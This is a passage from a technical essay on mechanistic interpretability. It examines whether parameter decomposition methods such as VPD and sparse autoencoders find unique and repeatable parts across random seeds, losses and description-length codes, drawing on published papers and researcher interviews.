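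The random and adversarial masks of SPD and VPD can distinguish them because the masks remove several parts at once. But when two parts can replace each other, as P and B can, the ablation rule doesn't determine which one counts as important, and the importance loss is the same either way.

VPD's frequency penalty can break this tie with an arbitrary split. Suppose P and B can replace each other at 100 positions in a batch, and B is also needed at 50 others. If P is marked as important at all 100 shared positions, the penalty is 949. If B is marked instead, it is 1,086. The lowest penalty, 937, comes from assigning 75 of the shared positions to P and 25 to B, so that each is marked as important at 75 positions in total. Nothing in the network corresponds to this division, and the penalty is the same whichever 75 shared positions are assigned to P. The importance predictor would probably settle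 on whichever division is easiest to learn.

Parts that cancel cause less trouble. Adding a piece C and its negative −C to the decomposition of a matrix leaves the sum unchanged, but under the ablation rule both would count as important wherever C has an effect, which raises the loss for no benefit. If one layer writes something and a later layer erases it, however, both parts really are in the weights, and VPD should mark both as important. If they are always used together, keeping them in separate groups does not lower the loss.

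### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of a network are unique. They trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations, then counted how many passed the standard tests of mechanistic interpretability.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They first searched for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

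They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. An algorithm passed if changing one of its intermediate values had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. There are 56 ways to write XOR with the permitted gates at the relevant depth. They tested only two, and both passed perfectly. These two algorithms could be matched to the neurons in a total of 159 ways.

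The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

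These results are strong evidence that reproducing a network's behaviour with a subset of its parts doesn't identify a mechanism, but weaker evidence against parameter decomposition. The circuit test removes everything outside the circuit at once, and VPD's developers rejected that test as too weak. Circuits with harmless extra parts also pass it, so the 85 circuits may not all be rival accounts. Méloux and colleagues did not count how many would still pass if the parts outside the circuit could be removed in any combination. However, most of the 45,543 explanations come from the second step, deciding which logic gate each neuron implements. A stricter ablation test would not settle that, and parameter decomposition also leaves it to the researcher.

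One pragmatic reply discussed in the paper is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and that there be a causal justification for leaving out any part.

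This last proposal is similar to the ablation rule. The pragmatic reply is to stop looking for a canonical decomposition, which is reasonable if the goal is to edit a model but not if it is to count the model's mechanisms.

### The weights and the function they compute

A network's function can have several implementations even when a particular network has only one. The absolute value of x, for example, equals both

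ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2 ReLU(x) − x

A network can compute the absolute value of x with two neurons, or with one neuron and a connection that carries x past it. The absolute value therefore has no single mechanism, but we can still ask which of the two a given network uses. Parameter decomposition addresses that question, since its parts must sum to the weights of one particular network. Méloux and colleagues also searched for algorithms in one trained network, but the tests they examined can accept several algorithms for the same weights.

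In many networks, the function constrains the weights more than this example suggests. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that in most ReLU networks, two typical settings of the weights that compute exactly the same function can differ only in the order of the neurons and a positive scale for each. Part of the proof rules out reversing a neuron's sign. Since ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u, reversing the sign leaves a difference of u multiplied by the neuron's output weights, and in a typical network the remaining weights can't cancel this difference. In the example above, the connection that bypasses the neuron cancels it.

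This theorem requires the two functions to agree exactly on every input. Networks that agree only on the training data, or only approximately, can have very different weights. The theorem also does not determine how to split the weights once we know them. For example, an identity matrix that always receives both inputs has fixed entries, but the way we divide it into two pieces is still arbitrary.

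A good decomposition should at least stay the same under weight changes that preserve the network's function, such as doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. After this rescaling, each rank-one piece keeps its rank and can be ablated on the same inputs, so the number of important pieces doesn't change. But APD's simplicity penalty does change, because it depends on the size of the weights.

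Moving a computation between layers causes a larger problem. Braun and colleagues want a decomposition that reflects the network's algorithm regardless of how its architecture distributes the computation. They acknowledge that APD does not achieve this because it measures rank separately in each matrix. If one network performs a computation in a single layer and another spreads essentially the same computation over several, the second may have a higher total rank, so the two networks can have different best decompositions under the same loss.

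## How far repeated runs agree

Even a loss with a single best solution is of little use if training ends at a different solution each time. Researchers can check for this without knowing the right decomposition by repeating the run with a different dictionary size, random seed or penalty and comparing the parts. With VPD, the number of parts hardly changed with dictionary size, but the parts themselves differed a lot from run to run.

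### Larger dictionaries

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their 67-million-parameter language model with half, two times and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main run. At all four sizes, VPD kept between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents alive, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. They report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed with VPD or SPD, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all of their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

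This is good evidence that VPD doesn't fill spare capacity with ever narrower parts, the way SAEs do in feature splitting. The ablation rule was meant to prevent this. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when capacity is short, because even the smallest run started with 19,456 subcomponents, almost three times as many as it kept.

The count also depends on what "alive" means. In these runs, a subcomponent is alive if it activates at least once per million tokens, which gives about 7,000 live subcomponents at the original capacity. In the main analysis, it is alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million, which gives 9,972 for the same run. This is puzzling because the first test should give the higher count. An importance can't exceed 1, so any subcomponent that passes the second test must activate on more than one token in a million. The lower count probably ignores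 weak activations or leaves out some of the matrices. In their training advice, the researchers prefer average importance for finding dead subcomponents, because very small activations are often meaningless and make it hard to choose a cutoff. The flat trend is convincing either way, but both counts are fair descriptions of the same run.

To check that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones, the team matched parts across dictionary sizes by the directions they write, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match.

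That 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because many subcomponents may have no match at all in another run. When two VPD runs differ only in their random seed, a subcomponent's write direction has an average similarity of 0.48 to its closest match in the other run, just below the 0.5 threshold. A low rate of multiple matches could therefore mean that the larger run kept each part whole, or that it found different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the pattern holds for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, so the choice of 0.5 alone doesn't explain the gap. Even so, the flat count is stronger evidence against splitting.

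### Different random seeds

For the seed comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times and trained five of each kind of transcoder. They measured agreement by MMCS, the average similarity of each part to its closest match in another run. Even random vectors have a closest match, so they also measured MMCS for VPD's initial vectors.

| Parts compared | MMCS between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions u | 0.48 |
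| VPD, read directions v | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained to copy activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to copy activations | 0.61 |
| Untrained VPD, write or read directions | 0.13 |
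| Untrained VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.01 |

The directions VPD finds in repeated runs are much more similar than expected by chance, but not similar enough to count as the same. A cosine of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

The 0.28 for whole subcomponents looks like a further disagreement but mostly follows from the other two numbers. If we treat each matrix as one long list of numbers, the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors:

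cos(u₁v₁ᵀ, u₂v₂ᵀ) = cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(v₁, v₂)

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.52 gives 0.25, close to the measured 0.28. Even a pair whose read and write directions both match at 0.9 scores only 0.81 as a whole, so a fair comparison with transcoders scores VPD's read and write directions separately. By that measure, repeated VPD runs agree slightly more than repeated runs of transcoders trained on the output, and much less than those of transcoders trained to copy activations.

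The measured average of 0.28 for whole subcomponents suggests that most have a mediocre match and few have an excellent one. The average of 0.48 would also be possible if 45% of the subcomponents matched at 0.9 and the rest matched no better than random vectors. But if the same subcomponents matched well in both directions, whole subcomponents would average about 0.37. If every subcomponent matched equally poorly, they would average 0.25, which is closer to the measured value.

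So VPD finds a stable number of parts across runs, but not the same parts. The two-by-two identity matrix shows how this can happen. SPD always needs two pieces to decompose it, but many different pairs work equally well. If all of VPD's disagreements were of this kind, the groups should match much better than the individual pieces, because a group stays the same however we divide it. Grouping raises the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't strong, because the clustering algorithm makes random choices and the team didn't tune it carefully.

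### Why copying activations gives more repeatable parts

Changing the training target affected the transcoders' agreement more than anything else in the table. Training on the model's output instead of on each layer's activations lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.44 for ordinary transcoders and from 0.61 to 0.35 for cross-layer transcoders.

Braun and colleagues had seen the same effect in GPT-2 small, where SAEs trained only on the KL divergence of the output learned quite different latents with different seeds. Ordinary SAEs learned similar latents across seeds, and so did SAEs also trained to match the activations in later layers. The researchers concluded that many sets of latents can produce the same output by different routes through the network.

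VPD also trains on the output, so its lower agreement between runs isn't surprising. But it reproduces hidden activations fairly well without being trained to. Under random masks, its squared error on them was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version trained to reduce that error. Different routes through the network may therefore explain little of the disagreement between VPD's runs.

Locally trained transcoders copy even variation that the network never uses. This variation is the same in every run, so copying it can raise their score, and the higher score doesn't show that they found the network's mechanisms. A method can become more repeatable by describing the data more closely, as principal component analysis does.

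### How much SAEs vary with the seed

Researchers disagree about how repeatable even ordinary SAEs are. Leask and colleagues found a close counterpart for 94% of latents in GPT-2 SAEs of equal size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found far fewer. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights, then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

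Repeated runs shared 42% of their latents for SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, but only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. More training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. If larger dictionaries were converging on a fixed list of features, one would expect overlap to increase with dictionary size. The local transcoders had only about 4,000 latents, so their 0.81 might not hold at larger sizes.

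Many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Researchers therefore can't tell from a latent's clear description alone whether another run would find it.

Part of the dispute is about the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of its largest latents on each input, whereas the older kind penalises the sum of all latent values. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less repeatable, even at the same sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that TopK makes high consistency attainable. When they matched latents one-to-one between runs on language model activations, their TopK SAEs had an average similarity of about 0.80. On artificial data, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97,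 compared with 0.63 for the older kind.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The average can be 0.80 even if 40% of the latents have no match above 0.7, for instance if those latents average 0.53 and the others 0.98. The artificial data were also very easy, with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, and an SAE set to match those numbers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is harder to achieve on real data. Their results support measuring consistency and trying to improve it, but they don't refute the claim that a large share of latents can vary between runs.

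Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared in either almost all or almost none.

The stable latents contributed most to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable latents had only a small effect on either, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Language model descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, such as word fragments, 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

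The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered a similar region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE learns a different set of directions for describing this region, much like using different axes for the same plane. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. The team also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on another SAE, which supports their suggestion more strongly than the overlap does.

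The researchers also built SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, so repeatable latents don't have to give much worse reconstructions. But this training, which used the ordinary loss, also made some of the selected latents less repeatable.

Choosing a different matching method wouldn't remove the instability. MMCS lets several parts in one run share a counterpart in the other, which could hide disagreement if a dictionary contains near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang found that such duplicates are common among the latents that contribute most to an SAE's activity. But Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results with one-to-one matching, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting stability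 across seeds and the rate of duplicates alongside reconstruction error. It also advises presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

### What agreement would prove

Runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Paulo and Belrose describe a case in which another team matched SAE features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. The collection's developers at Google DeepMind later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed, so some of the agreement between layers may have come from the shared starting point.

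An SAE's starting point can survive training because the SAE can score well without moving far from it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions were partly random. In one version, the dictionary directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. In two others, the dictionary or the encoder stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE trained.

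The best of these random baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on every standard test. On a 0-to-1 score for how well descriptions of latents predict their activity, a baseline scored 0.87 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of whether single latents track known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the baseline scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

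The 0.8 limit is restrictive because it lets each latent's direction turn by at most 37 degrees from where it starts. The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If the starting directions are uniformly random, even the closest is typically about 85 degrees from any given feature, so it could get no closer than about 48 degrees. An SAE can therefore do well on these tests while most of its directions are far from any fixed list of true features. This helps explain why different seeds can give different dictionaries with similar scores. Agreement between two runs should therefore count as evidence only if they started from independent random values.

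Independent runs can still share a bias. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common ones. Repeated runs could agree on these common features and miss the same rare ones, so agreement can't show that a decomposition is complete.

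Some evidence supports using agreement as a guide. In Song and colleagues' small artificial example, the similarity between runs rose and fell with their similarity to the true features. Consistency is therefore a useful proxy when the SAE has the right size and sparsity, but on a real model nobody knows whether it does. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two equally good runs find different parts, the training procedure hasn't identified a unique set, whatever the reason.

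### Penalties and other settings

VPD is less sensitive to dictionary size, the number of subcomponents, than to some of its other settings. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with more subcomponents than necessary, but ideally no more than about twice as many. They tune the penalty on the leftover weights by factors of ten. Varying the importance coefficient would be a harder test of stability because it interacts with the frequency coefficient, and raising one may require lowering the other.

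Another choice is the exponent p in the importance loss, the sum of gᵖ. Training starts with p at 2, which is easier to optimise, and lowers it steadily to 0.4, which is closer to counting the important subcomponents. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at the start and about 0.40 at the end, so the penalty on subcomponents of middling importance rises sharply. Parts that emerge early therefore form under a different penalty from the final one, which is another way runs could end up with different solutions.

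SPD avoids APD's sensitive choice of k. It has five settings besides those of the optimiser: three loss coefficients, p, and the number of random masks per step. In its best-known instability, SPD falsely split an output matrix when the importance coefficient was high, mostly because of negative masks.

Bushnaq and colleagues had let importances fall slightly below zero because cutting them off at 0 and 1 gives no training signal outside that range. Varying one coefficient tests the whole training procedure, so it can make the loss seem more sensitive than it is. Ruling out negative masks removed most of this problem, but that doesn't show that VPD's parts stay the same on a language model when the coefficients change.

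### Many faithful decompositions, or imperfect training?

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much their seed results matter. They find the idea of a single correct decomposition appealing, but suspect there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all mechanistically faithful, partly because neural networks learn well due to many different settings of the weights working. They consider agreement between seeds desirable, but think faithfulness is probably closer to the right goal for a decomposition method.

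It is plausible that a network has many good decompositions, since even simple cases don't have a unique one. But the analogy with training is loose. All five VPD runs decomposed the same network with fixed weights, and the fact that many networks can solve a task doesn't mean that any one of them has many good decompositions.

A simpler possible explanation for the seed results is that the five runs are different approximations to one decomposition that none of them has reached. Showing that several faithful decompositions exist would require at least two that pass the ablation test and still differ. The main VPD run fails a strong version of that test, the 160-step search for harmful ablations.

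Better training could help separate these explanations. If runs became more similar as they became more robust to harmful ablations, imperfect training would be the more likely cause of their differences. Paulo and Belrose did find that longer training increased the overlap between SAEs. If the similarity of VPD's directions stayed near 0.5 even for highly robust runs, the case for many equally faithful decompositions would be much stronger.

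## Whether choosing the loss amounts to choosing the decomposition

A computer searches for the decomposition, but people write the loss it minimises. The properties that define mechanisms in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* can conflict, and Bushnaq and colleagues explain in a footnote that in practice "we quantify how much we care about each property". What counts as a mechanism therefore depends partly on how they weight these properties. A critic can say that the method has only moved the analyst's judgment into the loss, where it is harder to notice.

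### Where the analyst's choices enter

Researchers have to choose the data, the measure of how far two outputs differ, the error to tolerate, the code that turns parts into bits, and the coefficients, and each choice can change the result. A method can separate two circuits only if some inputs use one without the other. Storing latent values at 8 bits instead of 3 can make a large SAE dictionary score better than a small one. When α is 5, VPD's clustering merges two parts that occur together half the time, but it doesn't when α is 10.

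The analyst also decides which runs to keep. Sharkey recalled in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, that APD needed a lot of tuning to give a decomposition that "made sense to us". For training VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues advise that the number of active subcomponents should be well below the rank of the matrices, since otherwise the decomposition simplifies little. This is sensible for getting a useful result, but it means that a run with many active parts looks badly tuned, even if the network really uses many parts at once.

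The same problem arises when summarising a set of numbers by one central value. For 1, 2 and 9, minimising total squared error gives the mean, 4, while minimising total absolute error gives the median, 2. Both values follow from the numbers, but the numbers alone don't determine which is the centre. For 1, 5 and 9, both losses give 5. The objection is therefore serious where reasonable losses give different parts, and weak where they agree.

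### Can description length settle it?

Braun and colleagues derived APD's loss from the minimum description length principle. Which decomposition has the shortest description depends on the code, even though bits seem to offer a neutral standard. One can design a code that gives any chosen decomposition the one-bit name "0", so the principle can't select a decomposition without some limit on the allowed codes.

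Kolmogorov complexity supplies a limit. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved that the programming language hardly matters. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The invariance theorem holds because a program in U can start with an interpreter for V and continue with the shortest V program for x. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, and the same argument works in the other direction. The problem with the rigged code is that its interpreter has to contain the whole favoured decomposition, which makes the theorem's constant c about as large as the decomposition.

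We can't use the theorem to tell which of two similar lengths is really shorter. Suppose c is 10,000 bits and decomposition A is 5,000 bits shorter than B in one language. A could then be up to 15,000 bits longer than B in the other language. Only a gap of more than 2c, here 20,000 bits, guarantees that the same decomposition is shorter in both languages.

Many rival decompositions are much closer than that. A few lines of code can convert the axis split of an identity matrix into the split rotated by 45 degrees, and a few more can convert it back, so the complexities of the two splits can differ by no more than roughly the length of those lines.

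A more basic problem is that Kolmogorov complexity gives no reason to split a network into components. A program that prints all the components needs only a short extra instruction to add them up, so the undivided network is never much more complex than the list of its components. In APD and VPD, the reason to split the network comes from counting only the components that each input needs.

A large enough dataset can outweigh the constant. If one decomposition saves 32 bits per token, it saves 32 million bits over a million tokens, which exceeds most plausible constants. But the theorem doesn't cover the codes used in practice. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use simple codes that ignore many regularities. For an SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active, sending the active latents as a set instead of an ordered list saves 159 bits per token, so the difference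 between these two codes grows with the data without limit.

### The price of a part

Measuring description length in bits also doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. VPD measures error by KL divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to send a token drawn from the original model's predictions using a code built for the masked model's predictions. This makes it possible to check whether VPD's coefficients correspond to a real code.

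Identifying 205 active subcomponents out of 9,972 takes over 1,400 bits per position, even as an unordered set. Sending the next token without a model takes at most 15.6 bits, because there are only 50,277 possible tokens. A code meant to send tokens as briefly as possible would therefore leave out every subcomponent. VPD keeps 205 because its penalties add only about 0.001 nats to the loss for each one. Naming one subcomponent would add 9.2 nats, about 9,000 times as much.

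VPD's penalty for a part reflects a judgment about how much detail is worthwhile, not a count of bits. This isn't an error, because the purpose of a decomposition is not to send tokens.

### What the receiver needs

If the aim isn't to send tokens, someone has to specify what the receiver will use the message for. A reader of the APD paper raised this problem by questioning a detail of its derivation. Braun and colleagues let two rank-one pieces that always act together share one name, but still counted α bits for each piece's attribution. The reader objected that a merged component has a single attribution, so α bits in total should be enough.

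One of APD's developers replied that the code is meant to include a value for every rank-one piece, and conceded that this part of the mathematics was unsatisfying. Suppose Bob computes the attributions and sends them to Alice. If she only needed to know which components to switch on in her own smaller version of the network, Bob could add up the values within each component and send only the totals. She must therefore want the separate values for something else. The developer didn't yet know what, but suggested that she might be studying how the network reached its outputs and want a short summary that takes little computation to unpack. The reader still thought that Alice had no use for the separate values, and suggested adding the preference for low rank as a separate requirement, though this would make the theory somewhat less unified.

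This detail can decide the result. With the developers' code, the five columns of the superposition network give a shorter description than the whole matrix once α is above about 2.9 bits. With the reader's code, the whole matrix would take 0.226 × α bits per example, against 0.25 × (log₂ 5 + α) for the columns. Its description would be shorter for every value of α, so the method would never split it. The expected answer therefore depends on Alice wanting two numbers for a two-dimensional part.

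Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two imagined readers behind VPD's clustering by assuming that longer causal graphs are harder for people to understand and that reusing the same parts across inputs makes explanations easier to combine. Both assumptions are plausible, and researchers could test them by experiment. But they concern the reader of the explanation, so examining the network's weights can't confirm them.

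In an earlier interview, Filan suggested to Sharkey that description length should be able to determine how many components APD uses, just as it can determine how many terms a polynomial should have in curve fitting. Sharkey answered that it can do this only once other quantities are fixed, such as the error and the simplicity of each component. Filan suggested measuring those in bits as well, for instance by rounding the network's weights and seeing how much its performance suffers, but added that the resolution would then be a setting too. Sharkey expected better methods to find a Pareto frontier, a set of decompositions in which none can improve on one measure without getting worse on another, but he wasn't sure that any single point on it would be the best.

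### What the network still decides

The analyst still can't get whatever decomposition they want, because some requirements are neutral between parts. For example, requiring the parts to sum to the weights excludes parts that have nothing to do with the network. But every valid split meets this requirement equally, so it can't be used to choose among them, as APD's mistaken split of an output matrix into 100 parts showed.

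The ablation rule narrows the choice much further. Once someone has fixed the inputs and the tolerated error, the network determines whether removing a part changes the output too much. VPD's nearly constant number of live parts suggests that the rule limits how finely a network can be split. But someone must also choose how thoroughly to search for a harmful ablation, and whether VPD passes depends on that choice.

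A loss that favors few active parts doesn't guarantee that few will be enough. How much accuracy is lost by using only a few depends on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network is modular, meaning that it doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If a network weren't modular, a strong penalty on active parts would ruin its output. SPD kept both pieces of the identity matrix even though dropping one would have lowered the penalty. The language model could do without about 98% of its live subcomponents at a typical position, with some drop in accuracy.

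Choosing the loss is therefore not literally the same as choosing the parts. Nobody could have listed VPD's emoticon subcomponents in advance from its loss alone. The analyst chooses the criteria for a decomposition, and the network determines which parts best meet them. But a slightly different loss can produce different parts, and no fact about the network determines which loss is right.

### Varying the choices

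Other people can change an explicit choice and see what happens, which is a clear advantage over an intuitive one. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that a setting may have pushed the decomposition too far if the reconstruction suddenly gets much worse, or if many causal importances take middling values instead of lying near 0 or 1.

The first sign would have exposed SPD's false split of an output matrix, even to someone who didn't know the expected answer, because the network's output became much less accurate at the same time. A sudden loss of accuracy is also easier to defend as a stopping point than a threshold chosen in advance, because where it occurs depends on the network.

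The second sign is weaker evidence for VPD, because its loss favours importances near 0 and 1 anyway. At the end of training, two subcomponents with importances of 0.5 add 1.52 to the importance penalty, while one at 1 and one at 0 add only 1. Importances near 0 and 1 may therefore reflect the penalty more than whether the network's parts are cleanly on or off.

A result that stays the same over a wide range of settings depends little on the analyst's choices. The five columns come close to this, since under the developers' code they are the same whether α is 5, 50 or 500 bits. Other parts are more sensitive, such as the pair that merges at one ordinary value of α and separates at another. It might therefore be better to report the range of settings over which each part stays the same than to call a whole decomposition stable or unstable.

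For language models, most of this evidence is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD runs that differ in capacity, random seed or whether they include a particular loss term. They don't compare the parts found under different penalties for an active subcomponent, where the objection is strongest. Runs that differ only in their seed already find rather different parts. The analyst also chooses the range, and tends to discard runs at either end as failures. Finally, all the runs use rank-one pieces of single matrices, so agreement among them wouldn't show that this is the right kind of part.

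### One decomposition at several levels of detail

Analysts may not need to choose a single level of detail. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing causal importance with a cut-off scale. A trained function would predict, for each subcomponent and input, how accurate a description has to be before it should include that subcomponent. A brief description would include only the most important subcomponents, and more accurate descriptions would add others until they recovered the model's full performance. The analyst's preferred level of detail would then affect which subcomponents the description includes without changing the subcomponents themselves.

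VPD already does a little of this. Raising the importance threshold for keeping a subcomponent from 0 to 0.5 increases the loss by only 0.08, although the importances weren't trained for this.

The proposal works only if the best short description uses some of the same parts as the best long one. This isn't guaranteed, because SAE latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. VPD could have a similar problem if training with a higher complexity penalty produced different subcomponents rather than a subset of the old ones. Comparing the subcomponents from runs with different penalties would test this directly.

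Descriptions at different levels may be compatible even when they appear to conflict. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that one rotation turns any day into the next. An analyst could describe this as one two-dimensional mechanism or as seven separate ones. Sharkey pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that a network may need both kinds. It can use the rotation to answer a question about the day after Tuesday, but it needs only one direction when a sentence simply calls for "Monday". Both descriptions would then belong in the same decomposition, and ablation on the two kinds of text could show which parts the network uses for each.

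### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a position between discovery and invention in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of their elements, even if no one has found it. He illustrated this with images of 900 dots that show the same black and white bars under different amounts of random noise.

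Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped 1% of the dots, one can describe the bars and then the exceptions, which take only about 73 bits. With 25% flipped, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so describing the bars still saves a little. With 50% flipped, it saves nothing, and by Dennett's standard the image no longer contains the pattern.

Two observers can also see different patterns in the same data, one preferring a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a more complicated pattern with fewer. Dennett held that if both make successful predictions, there may be no deeper fact about which has found the real pattern. They trade accuracy for brevity differently, but neither has made anything up, because the data limit how well any given pattern can fit them.

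Dennett's account of real patterns suits decompositions well, because a short description of a language model and a longer, more accurate one can both capture something real. It also gives a good answer to anyone who infers from the analyst's choices that the parts are fictions. But the account allows many real patterns and doesn't rank them, so it doesn't single out one decomposition as the right one.

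Dennett's standard is also too weak to identify mechanisms, because a pattern in a network's behaviour need not describe how the network produces it. An end-to-end SAE could capture a real regularity in the model's predictions through computations that the original model never performs. Unlike Dennett's account, parameter decomposition requires that the parts belong to the network's actual weights and that the network behave as expected when someone removes them.

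### What makes one explanation better than another

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities inside the model, follow a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. They then ask how to choose between explanations that meet these conditions. This question came up in practice when two research teams published explanations of the same small model that both seemed valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

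They answer with a list of explanatory virtues, properties that they take to be signs of truth. One is simplicity, which they measure in three ways: the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length, and its Kolmogorov complexity. They warn that these measures can rank explanations differently. In the example with three colours and three shapes, counting entities favours the six simple latents, while the usual SAE code can favour the nine combinations.

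They also define description length relative to a background theory, which covers what the receiver already knows. "This is an induction head" is a short explanation, but it works only for someone who knows the term. So even with a fixed code, the length of an explanation can depend on the receiver.

Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small edit increases

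log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small change can shorten, counting both the explanation and the data it leaves unexplained. This has a real advantage over a sum of hand-set penalties, because one bit of complexity always trades against one bit of accuracy. But the analyst still has to choose k, and very different explanations can each be the best in their own neighbourhood.

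Fruitfulness may do more to answer the objection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the probability an explanation gives to data that weren't available when someone proposed it. An analyst can tune a loss until the parts look sensible, but can't as easily tune it to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. The emoticon edit is a small example, since the subcomponent's apparent role predicted the effect of editing it. The researchers had picked a favourable case, however, so a fairer test would choose subcomponents at random and record the predictions before making any edits.

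The framework favors the explanation with more virtues, other things being equal, but two explanations may each be better on a different virtue. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each virtue, which is the same problem that SPD's footnote describes.

The companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), states a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithmic structure of networks that generalise. The paper argues that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if this were false. If it is true, preferring parts that people can understand needn't distort the account of the network, though there could still be more than one understandable account.

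### Sharkey's view

Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided about whether networks have a true decomposition, but he was more definite in the later interview with Nathan Labenz. SPD had found 50 rank-one pieces in one output matrix, which the paper then treated as a single mechanism. Labenz asked how the researchers knew that the pieces weren't 50 different things.

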